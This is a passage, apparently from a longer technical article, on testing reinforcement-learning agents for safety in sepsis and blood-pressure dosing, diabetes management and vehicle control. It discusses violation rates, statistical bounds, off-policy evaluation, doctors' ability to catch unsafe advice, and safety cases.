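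| Agent trained on | Sepsis: lactate below 4 | Low pressure: blood pressure at least 65 |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 97.5% | 77.8% |
| Similar patients | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| All training patients | 89.2% | 52.7% |

The first row is a best case, because a hospital could not train an agent on a new patient's complete record before treating that patient. The last row is closest to an agent for general use. In the low-pressure task, that agent left patients below the safe pressure for almost half the time.

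A likely reason is that the safety cost for this task did not include low blood pressure. It covered high blood pressure, lactate, urine output and oxygen. Low blood pressure only reduced the reward, where gains elsewhere could offset it. The budget was also generous. A patient whose lactate stayed at 3.6 would use exactly the permitted 0.8 per decision, although the benchmark treats levels of 2 or more as a warning sign.

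In the sepsis task, the reward may discourage treatment. It is based on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure that treats a higher vasopressor dose as a sign of weaker circulation. That makes sense when a doctor chooses the dose, because sicker patients need more, but an agent that controls the dose can improve the score immediately by giving less. The six variables describing each simulated patient don't include blood pressure, so the simulator can't directly show the harm of giving too little, and the rule against leaving low blood pressure untreated could not be written.

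Agents could also choose when to make their next decision, up to 36 hours later. In the low-pressure task, this raised the safe time of agents trained on the same patient from 77.8% to 96.3%. For sepsis agents trained on similar patients, safe time fell slightly, from 91.5% to 88.4%. During training, the cost counted only the patient's condition at the moment of each decision, so safety violations between decisions did not count toward the budget. Wang and colleagues' reported results do include those violations, because they measured safety over the whole 96 hours.

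Largely the same team addressed the gaps between decisions in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). They tightened the safety limit at each decision to leave a margin for what might happen before the next one, and let the agent choose when to make each decision. With constrained policy optimization and eight decisions, 100% of the simulated runs were safe, compared with 0.6% when the decisions were evenly spaced.

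"Safe" here meant that lactate stayed below 8.5 mmol/L in a simulator of a single patient. In the runs that were 100% safe, lactate averaged 6.2, above the level of 4 that *MedGym* treats as dangerous. A patient could be in danger by that standard throughout a run without a single violation. Readers therefore need to know the limit to interpret a violation rate of zero, and it helps to see how often the agent would have broken a stricter one.

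## Testing whether the agent complies

Whoever approves a finished agent needs to see its violations separately from its reward. The two sepsis agents had estimated values of 99.5 and 90, and neither number measures how often the agent broke a rule. The tester should also set the limit and the highest acceptable violation rate before testing, because it is tempting to adjust them after seeing the results.

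### What to divide by

Suppose two hospitals each test a dosing agent. The rule is that a patient with a blood pressure below 55 must receive a vasopressor.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| At-risk decisions (pressure below 55) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations | 200 | 500 |
| Violations per decision | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Violations per at-risk decision | 20% | 5% |
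| Patients with at least one violation | 180 (3.6%) | 50 (1%) |

Agent A has fewer violations per decision, but only because few of its patients had low blood pressure. When the rule applied, A broke it four times as often as B. At that rate, A would have committed 2,000 violations in B's hospital. The last row shows that B's violations involved only a few patients, with about ten violations each, which suggests that B mishandles a particular kind of patient.

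The rate per at-risk state can mislead too, because an agent partly controls how often it is at risk. For example, a careful car might get into 100 situations per 1,000 km where it could follow too closely, and do so in 10 of them. A car that weaves through traffic might get into 1,000 over the same distance and follow too closely in 50. The weaving car's rate is 5% and the careful car's is 10%, but the weaving car commits five times as many violations per kilometre. The tester should therefore report both how often the agent is at risk and how often it then breaks the rule.

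Counting violations also gives a pressure of 54 for a minute the same weight as a pressure of 35 for an hour, so the report should include how long each violation lasted and how far it went. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) do something similar for agents that manage diabetes in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They measure duration as the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and severity with a risk index that rises steeply outside that range. Their formula gives a reading of 70 a score of about 8, a reading of 54 about 18 and a reading of 40 about 36.

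### What zero violations proves

If an agent has a probability p of a violation in each trial, the probability of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%. For small p that happens when pn is about 3, so the bound is roughly

3/n.

After 10,000 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Similarly, the simulated lunar robot that broke no hard limit in 14 hours could still break one every 4.6 hours on average.

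Testing a limit of one violation per million trials requires three million trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the number of trials required rises to about 4.7 million. An intensive care unit that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year would take 3,000 years to treat three million. A simulator could run that many trials, but the result would apply to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate.

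The trials also have to be independent. If the 10,000 episodes came from only ten simulated patients, the agent could still be unsafe for up to 26% of patients, even with no violations. And if the rule applied in only 100 of the episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate when it applies is about 3%, which matters if the agent moves to a ward with sicker patients.

If developers find a violation, retrain the agent and rerun the same test episodes, a clean result may show only that they fixed the agent's behavior in those episodes.

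### Searching for the worst case

Random tests spend most of their time on ordinary situations. A search program instead varies the conditions, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a violation. If a rule says something must never happen, one violation shows that the agent does not comply. If the search finds no violations, the agent may still have a fault.

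Testing the agent in difficult situations can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a car can hit someone only when a pedestrian is hidden from view, which happens on one trip in 10,000. To keep collisions to at most one in a million trips, the car must hit the pedestrian on no more than 1% of those occasions. About 300 trials of that situation without a collision would support that limit, instead of three million ordinary trips. The argument fails if hidden pedestrians are more common than the tester thinks or if the car has another way to hit someone.

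*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle's reward included a penalty of 10 for hitting an obstacle and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. It had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and collide on no more than 10%. A separate verification team wrote its own test plan, which the developers could not see during development.

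| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle failed the 60% requirement when it started near the obstacle. But with 250 trials, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the drop from 60.8% could be chance. The developers' figure of 60.2% has a margin of three points, so it doesn't show that the vehicle met the requirement either.

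*Formal verification* calculates what could happen from every state of a model instead of sampling, so it can rule out events that are too rare to appear in tests, but its results depend on how accurate the model is. The verification team used the program PRISM to check a simplified model of the vehicle, and calculated a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of a collision. The team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 trials, so the calculation could not reveal a kind of accident that never happened in those trials.

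Someone also has to check the formula. The printed formula for reaching the goal actually requires a *collision* on at least 60% of missions, because the numeric codes for the two outcomes are swapped. The results suggest that the team ran the correct check.

### Testing under change

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for what happens when conditions change. The probability of a violation is at most

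α + Lδ,

where α is the probability under the original conditions, δ is the size of the change and L is how sensitive safety is to it. With α = 0.1%, L = 5% and δ = 0.2, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the original rate. Testers rarely know L, and the bound assumes that small changes have small effects, which isn't true of a sensor that fails completely. They therefore have to make the changes and count the violations.

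| Change | How to test it | What extra violations suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New site | Use patients, roads or robots that played no part in training | The agent relies on something specific to the training site |
| Sensor fault | Freeze, delay or shift one reading, but count violations from the true values | The agent has no safe response to bad data |
| Longer training | Train for twice as long and count violations along the way | The agent was still learning to get round the penalty |
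| Different reward scale | Double the task reward and retrain with the same penalty | The penalty was barely large enough |
| No mask or shield | Switch it off in a simulator | The agent depends on it |

The dosing agent's penalty of 9, for example, is just above its highest possible return of about 8.5. Doubling the reward would raise that return to about 17, so the penalty would no longer be certain to work.

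The rule itself may also need rechecking. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a constraint fixed at design time can become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change. For example, a car could always keep the required following distance when that distance is too short for ice.

Kwon and colleagues used eight constrained training methods to teach agents to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each agent on a single patient in one-day episodes. To measure the effect of new patients, they then tested the agents for seven days at a time on patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin. Their example safety targets are more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. The table shows four of the methods.

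| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient, but none did on the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had not learned to control glucose even on the training patient. A drop of ten percentage points means another 2.4 hours a day outside the safe range. Training on one patient makes this a harsh test, and a developer with data from many patients would probably see a smaller drop.

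The researchers also tested the agents with a shield that forecasts glucose after each of the agent's most likely actions and discourages the dangerous ones. Of the 24 combinations of training method and type of diabetes in their tables, two met both targets on new patients without the shield and 14 met them with it. The shield helped least among patients without an insulin pump, and with three of the methods it made their glucose swing more.

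This shield makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused needless corrections. A tester should count violations in that range separately, because a wrong insulin dose could do the most harm there.

### When the only data are records

A hospital cannot give an unproven policy to thousands of patients to see what happens. It usually has only records of what doctors did.

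If the rule concerns the decision itself, such as a maximum dose, a program can give the agent the recorded readings and count the forbidden doses it recommends. Festor and colleagues counted the four sepsis hazards this way. But the records contain only conditions that followed from the doctors' treatment, and the agent's doses might lead to conditions that aren't in the records.

If the rule concerns a result, such as blood pressure falling below 60, the hospital needs off-policy evaluation, the method that also produced the sepsis agents' estimated values. It usually gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. For each decision, the program divides the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose by the probability that doctors give it, then multiplies these ratios together to get the patient's weight.

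Most policies of this kind recommend exactly one dose in each state, so a single disagreement between the doctor and the agent reduces the patient's weight to zero. If the agent agreed with doctors on 70% of decisions, independently each time, it would match every decision for only about 1% of patients with 13 decisions.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted the matches for a sepsis policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167. If none of the 25 had a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 11%, even before allowing for how unusual these patients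 were.

The estimate can also favour a dangerous policy. One common method scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above both the doctors' policy and the trained one. That estimate counted only patients whom doctors had given neither treatment, and they were less sick to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejects statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis partly for this reason. The developers of the AI Clinician defended their evaluation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They saw no sign that it favoured the least sick patients, but agreed that the problem is very difficult.

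A simpler comparison is no more reliable. Researchers sometimes plot mortality against the difference between the recorded and recommended doses, and take it as a good sign if mortality is lowest where the two agree. Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern when the recommendations were random doses or no treatment, because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. The same objection applies to the survival comparison that Fang and colleagues used for their sepsis agent.

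Anyone who reports an off-policy estimate should therefore state how many patients it is based on. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do. A policy that offers several reasonable doses in each state also matches more records, and it leaves the final choice to the doctor.

### Can a doctor catch what is left?

A dosing agent that only advises may still be safe if doctors reject its bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six sepsis patients, played by a mannequin, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a computer's advice. The doctors then said whether they would stop the advised doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

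The researchers wrote the advice themselves. It was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two, who would have received far too much or too little of a drug. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% of doctors rejecting unsafe advice includes those who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it.

The human check misses 17% of unsafe advice, so it reduces harmful doses by a factor of about six, or twelve if every senior doctor steps in. If an agent recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, one still gets through about once in 6,000. Meeting a one-in-a-million limit would require a check that misses only one in 1,000 dangerous recommendations. Doctors who behaved as they did in the study would also stop about 290 safe recommendations in every 1,000 decisions, and might soon tire of questioning the system.

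In real practice, doctors may miss more than 17% of unsafe advice, because the study's unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the advice was unsafe, and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Colleagues can also weaken the check. When a researcher playing the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two of the 38 doctors changed their minds and accepted it. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at the computer's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more often at its explanations or the patient's chart.

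Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a more basic problem, which is that dosing advice adds little if doctors work out the right dose themselves every time, but they have to trust it blindly if they don't. A mask that enforces fixed limits at least lets them concentrate on the decisions that need judgement.

### The safety case

Test results are easier to judge when readers can see which danger each one addresses. A *safety case* shows this within a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Standards and regulations already require safety cases in industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

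*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds to the argument and supplies evidence for it, and a failure at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. The method is mainly for programs that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, where the agent generates its own data, by replacing the fixed data sets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.

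Their delivery vehicle shows how the links work for the rule about unsafe zones.

| Link | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Time in unsafe zones can damage the goods |
| Risk analysis | The risk becomes substantial at about 20 steps in total |
| Requirement | The vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones |
| Encoding | A penalty of 0.1 for each step in a zone |
| Evidence | 15.9 steps per mission on average in the developers' test, but 23.5 from starts near the obstacle |

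The vehicle failed near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the plans. The first result in the table is also incomplete. The requirement sets a limit for every mission, but the developers reported only an average. They should also have reported the share of missions that exceeded the limit.

Festor and colleagues used AMLAS in their 2022 sepsis study to link clinical hazards to the agent's safety requirements. The safety argument for such a system also has to cover the doctor. Hawkins and colleagues say the requirements should take account of human oversight and people's tendency to rely too much on automation. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that such approaches still do not fully address how doctors and AI work together. A hospital that relies on doctors to reject bad advice should therefore include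 evidence in its safety argument of how often they do so.

A safety case can also go out of date. Habli and colleagues argue that introducing an AI system changes how a hospital works, which can undermine the assumptions behind the system's approval. They say developers should therefore keep updating the case with data from actual use.
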